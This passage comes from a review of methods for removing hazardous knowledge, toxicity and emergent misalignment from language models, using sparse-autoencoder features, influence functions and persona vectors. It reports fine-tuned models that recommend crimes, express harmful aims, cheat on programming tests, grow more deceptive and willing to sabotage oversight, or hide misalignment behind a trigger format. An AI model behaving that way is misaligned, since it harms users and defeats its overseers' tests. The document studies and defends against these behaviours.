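Narrower targets are even harder to unlearn. Many studies use TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and must then forget some of them. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, found that using ordinary SAE features for unlearning harmed the knowledge the model should keep almost as much as the knowledge it should forget.

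They suggest that this happens because an SAE's training rewards it most for capturing whatever varies most. In one layer, the three main directions of the background data had about 329 times as much energy (average squared size) as the three main directions left in the forgotten authors' data after removing that background. An SAE therefore gains little from learning features specific to one author.

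Their alternative, SCALPEL, adds a second training objective that rewards the SAE for representing texts about the same author similarly and separating them from texts about everything else. The researchers scored each feature by dividing its activity on text about the target author by its activity on background text. The top five features averaged 1.9 with an ordinary SAE and 24.5 with SCALPEL. In tests on three models, SCALPEL was competitive with RMU and with Gradient Difference, which raises the loss on the text to be forgotten and lowers it on the rest.

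A larger SAE might also help. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) measured the rise in loss on forgotten text divided by the rise on retained text. In GPT-2 Large, going from about 4,000 to 64,000 features raised this ratio from 1.08 to 5.52, but in GPT-2 Small the ratio fell slightly, from 2.34 to 2.03. No layer was consistently best across models.

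The result for GPT-2 Large seems to contradict SAEBench, where larger SAEs usually did worse at removing gender from a classifier. The most likely explanation is that an author is a much narrower target than gender, so it suits the narrow features of a large SAE.

All three methods leave the weights unchanged, so they are unsuitable for a model that the developer plans to release openly.

### Writing the removal into the weights

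In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) use SAE features to guide fine-tuning. They pick features that are much more active on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field. They then train the model to suppress those features on the hazardous text, while penalizing changes to its activations on harmless text. The trained model runs without the SAE.

The table gives accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, ordinary biology and general knowledge. Fluency is rated from 0 to 2 on text about related subjects.

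| | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| No repair | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| **Gemma 2 2B** | | | | |
| No repair | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

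CRISP removed 86% of Llama's accuracy above the 25% expected from random guessing, and RMU removed 78%. On Gemma, RMU removed slightly more than CRISP (91% against 85%), but the model lost 6.5 points on ordinary biology, compared with less than one under CRISP. Choosing features seems to have helped mainly by preserving related knowledge. Both methods reduced fluency considerably.

Ashuach and colleagues leave open whether someone could recover the removed knowledge, but other researchers have tested this for similar methods. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces PISCES, which uses SAE features to edit the weights without fine-tuning. On Gemma, it left 14.3% of the original accuracy on the erased concept and 84.1% on similar subjects. After the model was trained on text about the concept that did not contain the test answers, accuracy on the concept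 rose to 51.5%, compared with 85.4% for the method that had come closest to PISCES at erasing it. On Llama, PISCES did worse, at 65.4%.

Suslik and colleagues think much of this recovery happens because the methods edit only the MLPs. A model also stores knowledge in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embedding for "Hogwarts" may already link it to Harry Potter, which would help the model relearn faster.

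Their method, EMBER, rewrites the embeddings as sums of shared directions, each used by only a few tokens. It selects the directions that occur mostly in tokens from text about the concept, uses a language model to check them, and subtracts them from the relevant tokens. This changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Adding EMBER to RMU and CRISP lowered accuracy after relearning by 31–33% on Llama and by 16–24% on Gemma. Combining EMBER with a third method, which edits the MLPs using directions found by a similar factorization, lowered Llama's accuracy after relearning to 35%, compared with 70–76% for earlier methods.

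The control experiments make this good evidence for localization. When Suslik and colleagues used EMBER alone on Llama, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased concepts was 45.8%. Accuracy was 69.6% when they replaced the same tokens' embeddings with an average, and 76.9% when they added noise instead. The result therefore depended on the choice of direction as well as the choice of tokens.

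Open-ended questions also revealed a tradeoff that the multiple-choice results did not show. With CRISP alone, Llama answered 4.8% of these questions when they were about the erased concepts, but only 43.4% when they were on similar subjects. Adding EMBER raised these figures to 10.8% and 56.0%, so Llama kept more of its other knowledge but also slightly more of what it was meant to forget.

None of these edits has been shown to resist retraining as well as filtering the pretraining data does, though the studies differed in the knowledge removed, the models and the amount of retraining. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the layers where a model looks up facts, but retraining still recovered some of the removed knowledge. The evidence favors filtering for developers who can choose before pretraining, but editing is usually the only practical option for a finished model.

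### Toxic language

Toxic language is more a tendency than a piece of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues studied models that other researchers had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for behavior that needs no precise knowledge.

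Preference training also has limits. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues found that DPO made a language model polite by training it to avoid activating directions that promote toxic words, but the directions remained in the model.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, found similar evidence in Pythia-1B. For 426 prompts where the original model predicted a toxic next word, they estimated that word's probability at each layer. After DPO, the model still promoted toxic words from about the tenth layer on. It differed from the original only in the last three layers, where the average probability fell from 0.16 to 0.13.

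IF-Guide, their own repair, starts from training data. It grew out of their failed attempt to reduce toxicity by deleting the documents with the highest influence scores. Coalson and colleagues made several changes:

1. They subtract each example's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text. This lowers the scores of common words and punctuation, which affect both.
2. They score individual tokens, since a long document may contain only one toxic sentence.
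3. They favor documents with many high-scoring tokens, include the tokens on either side of each, and stop at 2% of the training data.
4. They keep the selected tokens in the data but train the model not to predict them.

The new training loss is

−Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

The first sum is the ordinary training loss. The second falls as the model makes the selected tokens less likely. The researchers set its weight, λ, to 1.

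They tested the method by having models complete up to 10,000 prompts 25 times each. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of Pythia-1B's 25 completions was toxic. Lower perplexity is better, and the last column shows accuracy at predicting the final word of a passage. RAD (reward-augmented decoding) uses a second model to steer the first away from toxic words as it generates text.

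| Repair | Prompts with a toxic completion | Fix rate | Perplexity | Final word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | – | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Delete texts with banned words | 44.8% | 24% | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Delete texts that a classifier rates toxic | 35.7% | 40% | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 43.3% | 27% | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 13.8% | 77% | not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 89% | 22.22 | 46.4% |
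| IF-Guide and RAD | 2.0% | 97% | not reported | 47.4% |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity more than any other single method, but perplexity rose by 19%, and by 29% on Llama 3.2 1B. Coalson and colleagues attribute the greater damage in larger models to the small training set of a billion tokens.

Applying IF-Guide to an already trained model worked much better, so engineers have good reason to try this version first. The share of prompts with a toxic completion fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, while perplexity rose by no more than 0.5%. About 400 million tokens of further training, a tenth of the compute used for pretraining, were enough for a large reduction in toxicity.

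Scoring a billion tokens with Llama 3.2 1B would take 145 hours on one GPU. Using a smaller model and some shortcuts reduced this to 7.5 hours, and the tokens the small model chose worked about as well.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the influence scores, because IF-Guide differs from the deletion methods both in how it chooses text and in what it does with that text. When the researchers deleted data from the training set of a smaller model, Pythia-160M, choosing the data with a toxicity classifier worked much better than choosing it with plain influence scores. The classifier-based deletion cut the share of prompts with a toxic completion from 56.0% to 30.4%, with no rise in perplexity. This test favored the classifier, because the researchers used the same one to judge the completions. A fairer test of the scores would apply IF-Guide's penalty to text that a classifier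 had chosen.

The mechanistic alternative in the same experiments was weak. The researchers estimated a "toxicity direction" from the difference between average activations on toxic and harmless prompts. Subtracting it from the original model's last-layer activations lowered the average score of the most toxic completion only to 0.47, while IF-Guide lowered it to 0.118 on the full set of prompts. But subtracting a single direction at the last layer is about the simplest kind of steering, so better interventions on the model's internals might do much more.

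The IF-Guide model could evidently still produce toxic text and had learned to suppress it, which is what the penalty trains it to do. When Coalson and colleagues subtracted the steering direction they had computed for the model, its toxicity score rose to the maximum, 1.0. This result casts doubt on their claim that IF-Guide's models avoid toxic concepts entirely, which they base on the finding that toxic words never had an average probability above 0.004 at any layer. IF-Guide therefore meets the second definition of unlearning better than the first, even though it works through the training data.

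## Experiments on misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning

In those experiments, anyone could find the toxic text in the training data. A model can also learn to behave badly in ways that none of its training examples show.

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples from a 6,000-example dataset of bad career advice. In one example, a digital strategist asks which marketing courses to take, and the assistant recommends posting on social media at random and avoiding formal education. The researchers asked the fine-tuned model 44 questions, nearly all unrelated to careers, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and how to put out a pan of burning oil. A second language model classified about 45% of the answers as misaligned. Before the fine-tuning, it had classified more than 95% of OLMo's answers as aligned.

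Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on careers, health, law, cars and several other subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model's first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not have this effect.

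Researchers have applied both mechanistic explanations and data attribution to emergent misalignment more than to any other behavior. It is convenient to study because they have the original model, the misaligned model and all the fine-tuning data. It is also artificial, since language models wrote the bad advice used for training and every example is bad. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed human-written data, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned unless the model had also become incoherent.

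### Comparing features before and after

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of its pretrained version. They then searched in four steps:

1. Run GPT-4o on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and record each feature's average activation.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activation rose the most.
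3. Steer the original model toward each of these, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Steer the misaligned models away from those ten features, to see whether their answers improve.

Wang and colleagues call the feature that caused the most misalignment the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and is also active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

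Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Some of those characters would give bad advice, so strengthening one of them is an easy way to fit the fine-tuning data, and the rest of that character's behavior comes with it. Direct support comes from an experiment in which steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona, without any training, lowered its loss on every wrong-advice dataset and raised it on nearly all the correct ones.

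OpenAI reports that steering away from the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal advice.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They asked each model eight questions, 30 times each. After fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, Llama 3.1 8B gave 55 misaligned answers out of 240, and steering with one feature reduced this to 4. Results were similar for two of the other models. These results are for the best of about 30 candidate features per model, so new questions would probably show somewhat smaller gains. Models fine-tuned on bad security advice were harder to repair.

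Llama was repaired by strengthening a feature that fine-tuning had weakened, which is related to the model describing its role as an assistant. In Gemma 2 9B, strengthening a weakened feature for polite expressions of uncertainty had the same effect. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports the same pattern in GPT-4o. The feature whose activation fell the most is for explanatory, instructional text, and is also highly active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. All the other weakened features that repaired the models when strengthened made them less coherent.

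The original search would have missed this repair because it considered only features that had strengthened, and kept only those that could cause misalignment in an aligned model. Many of the weakened features can't cause misalignment that way, but restoring them makes a misaligned model behave. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that a feature's ability to cause misalignment did not predict its ability to repair it. Similarly, research on stored facts found that the layer that carries a fact is often not the best one to edit.

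Reading the features did help to narrow the search. Vetter and colleagues compared their hand-picked features with 50 random ones per model, drawn from the same lists of features that had changed the most. Steering toward the hand-picked features made 2.2% to 4.6% of answers misaligned on average, compared with at most 0.2% for the random ones. However, this control tested only whether features could cause misalignment, and just one in five of the hand-picked features clearly could.

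The side effects of steering are harder to judge. The 10% limit on incoherence is generous, since a chatbot that gave nonsensical answers a tenth of the time would be unusable. A coherence score also doesn't measure whether a steered model has become worse at arithmetic or more reluctant to write a villain's dialogue.

### Ranking features by attribution

A feature's activation can rise during fine-tuning even if the feature doesn't cause the misaligned behavior, and may hardly rise even if it does. Comparing activations also requires a closely related model that behaves well. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimated each feature's effect on the bad answers, which requires only the misaligned model.

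They used a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. For prompts that sometimes led to a misaligned answer and sometimes to an acceptable one, they collected 35 pairs, each with one answer of each kind. They then scored every feature at every token of the prompt:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

- a is the model's activation at that token, and ā is its average over a wide range of prompts.
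- d is the feature's direction, so (a − ā) · d is how far the feature is above its usual level.
- g is the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to a, so g · d is how fast the loss changes as the feature grows.

This is attribution patching along a single direction. It estimates how much resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss on the answer, making that answer less likely.

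Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average, and the loss on the misaligned answer falls by 0.2 for each unit. The feature's score for that answer is −(−0.2) × 2, or 0.4. If the loss on the acceptable answer rises by 0.1 per unit, the score for that answer is −0.2. The difference, 0.6, is the feature's final score for this pair at this token. Taking the difference removes what the two answers have in common, such as being in English or being about health. The researchers averaged these differences over the tokens and the pairs, and kept the 100 highest-scoring features.

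To check the ranking, the researchers steered with each of the 100 features chosen by attribution and each of the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. The attribution list contained more features that could reduce or increase misalignment, and the average change was larger. An engineer with enough compute to test only 100 features should therefore choose them by attribution. The method still requires prompts that sometimes bring out the bad behavior, which is a problem if the behavior is very rare or nobody has noticed it.

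In a second case, the model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers used 148 pairs of answers, and attribution again gave the better list. Surprisingly, the same feature came first in both cases. It is most active on heated political argument, and it promotes words like "outrage" and "unacceptable". Steering toward it made the text aggressive and inflammatory, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. It raised misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list.

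Flattering a user and expressing a desire to harm humanity share an internal cause, which few people would have guessed and which reading the training data would be unlikely to reveal. Engineers who find one fault therefore have a reason to test for the other. But the 53% and 40% figures come from making a model worse, so they don't show that suppressing this one feature would fix both problems. Suppressing it might also weaken the model's ability to write a forceful argument on request.

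### Blocking the features during training

Engineers can also use features to prevent the misalignment. This is useful when the fine-tuning data teaches the model something they want but causes misalignment as a side effect, so they can't just discard the data.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, ablates chosen concepts in the model's activations during fine-tuning. This prevents the model from fitting the data by strengthening those concepts. According to Paulo and colleagues, models trained with CAFT learned the narrow task but showed less misalignment outside that task.

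Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of ablation. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice and found 20 features that could both cause and repair the resulting misalignment. They then started again from the original model with a new training loss:

ordinary loss + λ × blocking loss

The blocking loss compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. If a harmful feature is at 2.0 in the original and 2.5 in the model in training, it adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the loss. If the feature falls to 1.5, it adds nothing. For features that fine-tuning had weakened, the loss penalizes decreases instead of increases.

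Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Setting λ to 1,000 reduced this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. Setting λ to 100,000 reduced misalignment to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu got a better result by also freezing the layers after the one where they applied the penalty. This cut misalignment from 38% to 3% and left coherence nearly unchanged.

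The features they found with financial advice also worked when they fine-tuned on six other kinds of bad data. Across those six, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points. The model's performance on the narrow task, giving bad advice, fell by about 4%. This task stands in for a useful skill that developers would want to preserve. It probably makes the test harder than usual, because the skill and the side effect are so alike.

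The control experiments make BLOCK-EM some of the better evidence that a mechanistic explanation can guide a repair. Penalizing random features, or the features that had changed the most, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all, so it was worth running steering tests to find which of the changed features caused the misalignment.

However, the misalignment gradually returned when training continued for several epochs (passes through the data), even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied activations from the original model into one whose misalignment had returned. When they did this at the penalized layer as the model wrote each token, the misalignment disappeared, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer. It had apparently moved to directions that the 20 features did not cover. A second search found new features that could control the misalignment, and penalizing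 both sets kept it lower. An engineer using this method would have to keep testing for misalignment during a long training run.

### Which bad examples matter

Paulo and colleagues asked whether some pieces of bad advice contribute more to emergent misalignment than others. An influence function requires a single number for the behavior, so they had the misaligned OLMo model answer each question ten times and used the judge's scores. Answers better than the average for that question counted in one direction and worse ones in the other. Like the pairs of answers in OpenAI's method, this contrast keeps the influence scores from picking out examples that merely taught the model to give advice.

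They ranked the 5,900 examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them and trained again. For each condition they trained 12 models, using four random starting points and three data orders, to reduce the role of chance. These are the results for career advice:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
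| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |

The ranking clearly contains information, because removing the same number of examples lowered or raised misalignment depending on which examples were removed. But removing examples based on the ranking was a weak repair. It lowered misalignment by 5 points out of 45, a fix rate of about 11%.

The fix rate is small because every example is harmful. Removing a fifth of the data leaves 4,720 pieces of bad advice, far more than it takes to misalign the model, so even good attribution scores can't raise the fix rate much. When Paulo and colleagues trained on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, misalignment was slightly higher than with the full dataset.

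The examples also differ in their effect. Depending on which 5% of them the researchers chose, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 20% to 60%. So even deleting 95% of the data and keeping only the least influential examples would leave a model that gives misaligned answers 20% of the time. Someone who knows that a whole dataset is bad should discard all of it, which doesn't require influence scores.

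The scores were informative in the middle of the ranking too. The researchers divided the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained on each group separately. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential group raised misalignment by 20 points and the least influential lowered it by 20, with a fairly steady trend in between. This is partly because models learn the narrow task less well from low-influence examples. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice a little under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full dataset.

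It is less clear what makes an example influential. One of the most influential answers says that the Go programming language is only for games and recommends a certificate in typewriting, while one of the least influential recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Influential answers tend to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities had a smaller effect on misalignment than selecting them by influence scores.

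In a seemingly contrary result, Wang and colleagues found that datasets made up entirely of subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than datasets of obviously wrong advice. The difference may come from the grading. Their judge graded absurd or satirical answers separately from misaligned ones, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers.

### A harmfulness classifier as the alternative

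A developer who wants to remove harmful examples would normally use a classifier. Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with WildGuard, which classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe without using the internals of the model under repair. WildGuard marked all the bad advice unsafe, so they ranked the examples by its confidence.

WildGuard was much less useful for this dataset. Removing the 20% of examples it rated most harmful had no significant effect on misalignment, and removing the 20% it rated least harmful raised misalignment only to about 47%. This is some of the clearest evidence for influence scores, because it shows that how harmful an example looks is a poor guide to how much it changes the model. The comparison is a little unfair, because WildGuard's confidence wasn't designed for ranking harmful answers against each other. WildGuard did do better at choosing small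 subsets to train on.

EK-FAC's advantage over WildGuard nearly disappeared when the researchers trained on half good and half bad career advice, which is closer to the mixed data developers usually face. Given one bad and one good example chosen at random, WildGuard ranked the bad one as more harmful 99.98% of the time, and EK-FAC gave it the higher influence 91.7% of the time. Removing the top fifth of examples by either ranking lowered misalignment by about the same amount, with EK-FAC slightly ahead even though it removed fewer bad examples. When the researchers trained on only the safest fifth according to either method, the model did not become misaligned.

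For a mixed dataset like this one, the classifier is the better choice for most developers. It separates good advice from bad almost perfectly, so they could remove nearly all of the bad half. They also wouldn't have to train a misaligned model first, which the influence method needs to compute its scores. Influence scores would be more useful if harmless-looking examples were causing the problem, but this experiment did not test that.

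Influence scores also tend to work best when they come from the model whose training data is being filtered. Paulo and colleagues scored the same examples with models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually changed misalignment less than filtering with OLMo's own. Models from the same family were not reliably better substitutes. A published list of the most dangerous examples would therefore be of limited help to other developers.

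Developers can at least reduce the computation by using gradient similarity, which was much faster than EK-FAC and nearly as effective. Computing the scores from only half of the test questions gave similar results on the full set, so the method was not just fitting the questions the researchers used to measure success.

### Training on good examples instead

Wang and colleagues also tried a much simpler repair. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code from 6,000 examples and fine-tuned it further on secure code. OpenAI reports that 120 examples were enough to reduce misalignment to 0%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5% after 35 training steps.

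An engineer can make this repair without knowing which features changed or which training examples changed them. The engineer only has to notice that the model is misbehaving and have a few hundred good answers. By comparison, Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on 136 billion tokens before they could look for a persona feature.

| Repair | Model and bad data | Misaligned answers | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
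| Steer with one feature | Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 22.9% → 1.7% | 93% |
| Steer with one feature | Qwen 2.5 7B, medical | 20.7% → 2.5% | 88% |
| Steer with one feature | Gemma 2 9B, medical | 27.5% → 1.3% | 95% |
| Penalize 20 features in training (λ = 1,000) | Llama 3.1 8B, financial | 40% → 21% | 48% |
| The same, with λ = 100,000 | Llama 3.1 8B, financial | 40% → 2.8% | 93% |
| Remove the most influential 20% | OLMo 3 7B, career | 45% → 40% | 11% |
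| Fine-tune on 120 secure programs | GPT-4o, insecure code | down to 0% | 100% |

The models, questions and judges differ between rows, so small gaps mean little. The low figure for removing data also reflects a dataset in which every example was bad. Even so, steering and benign fine-tuning both removed nearly all the misalignment that these tests could detect, and benign fine-tuning took far less work. Benign fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the repair remains if the developer releases the model.

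The repair was less complete than the last row suggests. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behavior had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The unrelated examples mainly stopped the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects.

Good examples can also go into the original fine-tuning run. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared this with several other defenses. Adding random benign examples reduced misalignment only moderately and made answers less coherent. Adding examples with answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, excluding refusals, gave the best results overall. Steering with a persona vector, a direction for a trait such as "evil",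 prevented misalignment well but could stop a model from learning its task in reinforcement learning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that BLOCK-EM balanced safety and task performance better than four other defenses, but they did not test mixing in benign data, so it is unclear which of the two methods an engineer should prefer.

Mixing in good data can also hide misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembles the coding data, 22.3% were misaligned. The examples that Kaczér and colleagues select might work better than ordinary chat, but anyone who relies on mixing should test with prompts that resemble the bad data.

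Benign fine-tuning after the bad data held up much better. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with the coding format. The original model gave no misaligned answers, so a small part of the misalignment remained, concentrated in two of the eight questions. The steering experiments mostly used the standard questions, so they could have missed similar leftover misalignment.

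Features may be more useful for noticing such hidden faults than for repairing them. When Wang and colleagues mixed as little as 5% bad data into a fine-tuning set, the toxic persona feature became more active even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues later showed that models trained on a mix with 5% insecure code could give misaligned answers if the prompt asked for a Python string. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o learned to cheat on programming tests and also scored 0% on the standard questions, but the toxic persona feature again became more active. Further tests found that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The 0% score alone would have given an engineer no reason to run those tests or to fine-tune the model on good examples.

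## Experiments that use internal features to rank training data

The experiments on emergent misalignment used internal features and influence scores separately. Engineers can also combine them by finding a direction in the model's activations that represents the unwanted behavior and ranking the training examples by it. Influence functions usually target the probability of a specific answer, which depends much more on that answer's wording than a direction for a trait such as malice does.

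### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in activation space for a character trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can build one automatically from a short description of the trait:

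1. Turn the description into one set of instructions that calls for the trait and another that discourages it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both sets of instructions.
3. Average the activations at one layer over each group of answers, and subtract the second average from the first.

The subtraction removes what the two groups have in common, such as being about the same questions. Engineers can then suppress the trait by subtracting the vector while the model runs, or watch the activations to see when the trait appears.

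Researchers can also steer a model during fine-tuning by adding a persona vector, such as one for evil, and removing it afterward. The steering already supplies the shift in activations that would help the model fit the bad examples, so training changes the weights less in that direction. Kaczér and colleagues tested this persona-vector defense.

To predict what a training example will teach, researchers compute its projection difference:

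vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, x is the prompt, y is the answer in the training data, and y′ is the model's answer before fine-tuning. The activations a are averaged over the answer's tokens.

Suppose a training answer advises a diabetic to skip insulin doses. The model's activations on that answer have a projection of 3.0 on the evil vector, while those on its own answer to the same prompt have a projection of 0.5. The difference is 2.5, so training on this example should make the model more evil. Another prompt asks for a villain's speech. The training answer again scores 3.0, but the model already writes such speeches, and its own answer scores 2.9. The difference is only 0.1, so this example should teach the model little.

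Since the score uses only the original model, an engineer can screen a dataset before training on it.

### From an influence function to a dot product

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, connected this score to influence functions. Their derivation starts from the usual formula, −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z), for the effect of training example z on behavior φ, and simplifies it step by step:

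1. **Change the target.** Let φ be vᵀa(x), the activation of the concept v on a test prompt and its answer x. This gives Concept Influence, −∇(vᵀa(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z). It discards whatever part of the behavior v doesn't capture. It also leaves out weights in later layers, which can't affect an activation that comes before them.
2. **Set H to the identity matrix.** This discards the curvature of the loss, and with it the information about how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in the weights.
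3. **Split each gradient in two.** The Jacobian J is a table of how each number in the activation changes with each weight. By the chain rule, the score becomes −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ ∇ₐℓ(z), where ∇ₐℓ(z) is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. This step discards nothing.
4. **Drop the Jacobians.** Replacing J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity leaves −vᵀ∇ₐℓ(z). The discarded product measured how far a change in the weights learned from z would carry over to x. The test prompt appeared nowhere else, so the score no longer depends on it.
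5. **Replace the gradient.** −∇ₐℓ(z) is the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Approximating it by a(x, y) − a(x, y′), where x is now the training prompt, gives the projection difference. This discards the loss itself, including how surprising the model finds each token.
6. **Drop the model's own answer.** What remains is vᵀa(x, y), which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter. It discards the comparison with what the model already does, so the villain's speech now scores as high as the insulin advice.

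The paper's formulas omit the minus sign after the first equation, but only with that sign does a high score mean that an example strengthens the concept.

The fifth step of the derivation is less rigorous than the others, because the gradient describes a small change to the activations on one text, while the projection difference compares the activations on two different texts. The derivation therefore gives a reason to use projection difference as a shortcut, but doesn't show how large its error might be.

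The shortcuts save a great deal of time. These are the times for scoring 1,000 examples:

| Method | Seconds | Model it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | Fine-tuned |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Fine-tuned |
| Projection difference | 142 | Original |
| Vector filter | 57 | Original |

The first two figures don't include estimating H⁻¹, so the real gap is larger. Projection difference takes longer than the vector filter because the model has to write its own answer to every training prompt.

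### Filtering half-harmful datasets

Kowal and colleagues compared the four methods on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad. The bad halves contained extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or flawed solutions to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The flawed solution doubles 48 instead of halving it and gives a total of 144 rather than 72.

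The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each mixture, ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom and trained again. A language model then rated the retrained models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy. For the gradient-based scores, the researchers used the fine-tuned model's most evil (or most sycophantic) answers as test cases. Using the top five answers gave much the same results as using only the top one.

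Concept Influence beat classical influence functions on every dataset and for both traits. It separated bad examples from harmless ones more cleanly, and removing examples by its ranking had more predictable effects. The two methods take the same time, so an engineer who has a persona vector and already plans to compute influence scores has little reason to use the classical version.

The results for the two shortcuts depended on the dataset. For the evil trait, both did better than classical influence functions on opinions and medical advice. On the math data, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. This makes sense because an answer that doubles 48 incorrectly doesn't sound evil. Training on such answers can still change the model's character, but predicting this requires information about how they affect the weights, which the vector filter discards. Projection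 difference did better than the vector filter on the math data, although the gradient-based methods were still more reliable.

Projection difference was the best of the four methods for reducing sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the original model was already slightly sycophantic, with a score of about 5, so subtracting its own answers picks out the examples that would make it more sycophantic. For Llama, the vector filter also worked well on these two datasets.

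Training on a small part of the data could do more harm than training on all of it. Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of about 1% for the model trained on the full insecure-code mixture and around 10% for a model trained only on the highest-ranked examples. This may be partly because the full mixture also contained thousands of harmless answers. But Paulo and colleagues found large differences between examples even when all were bad.

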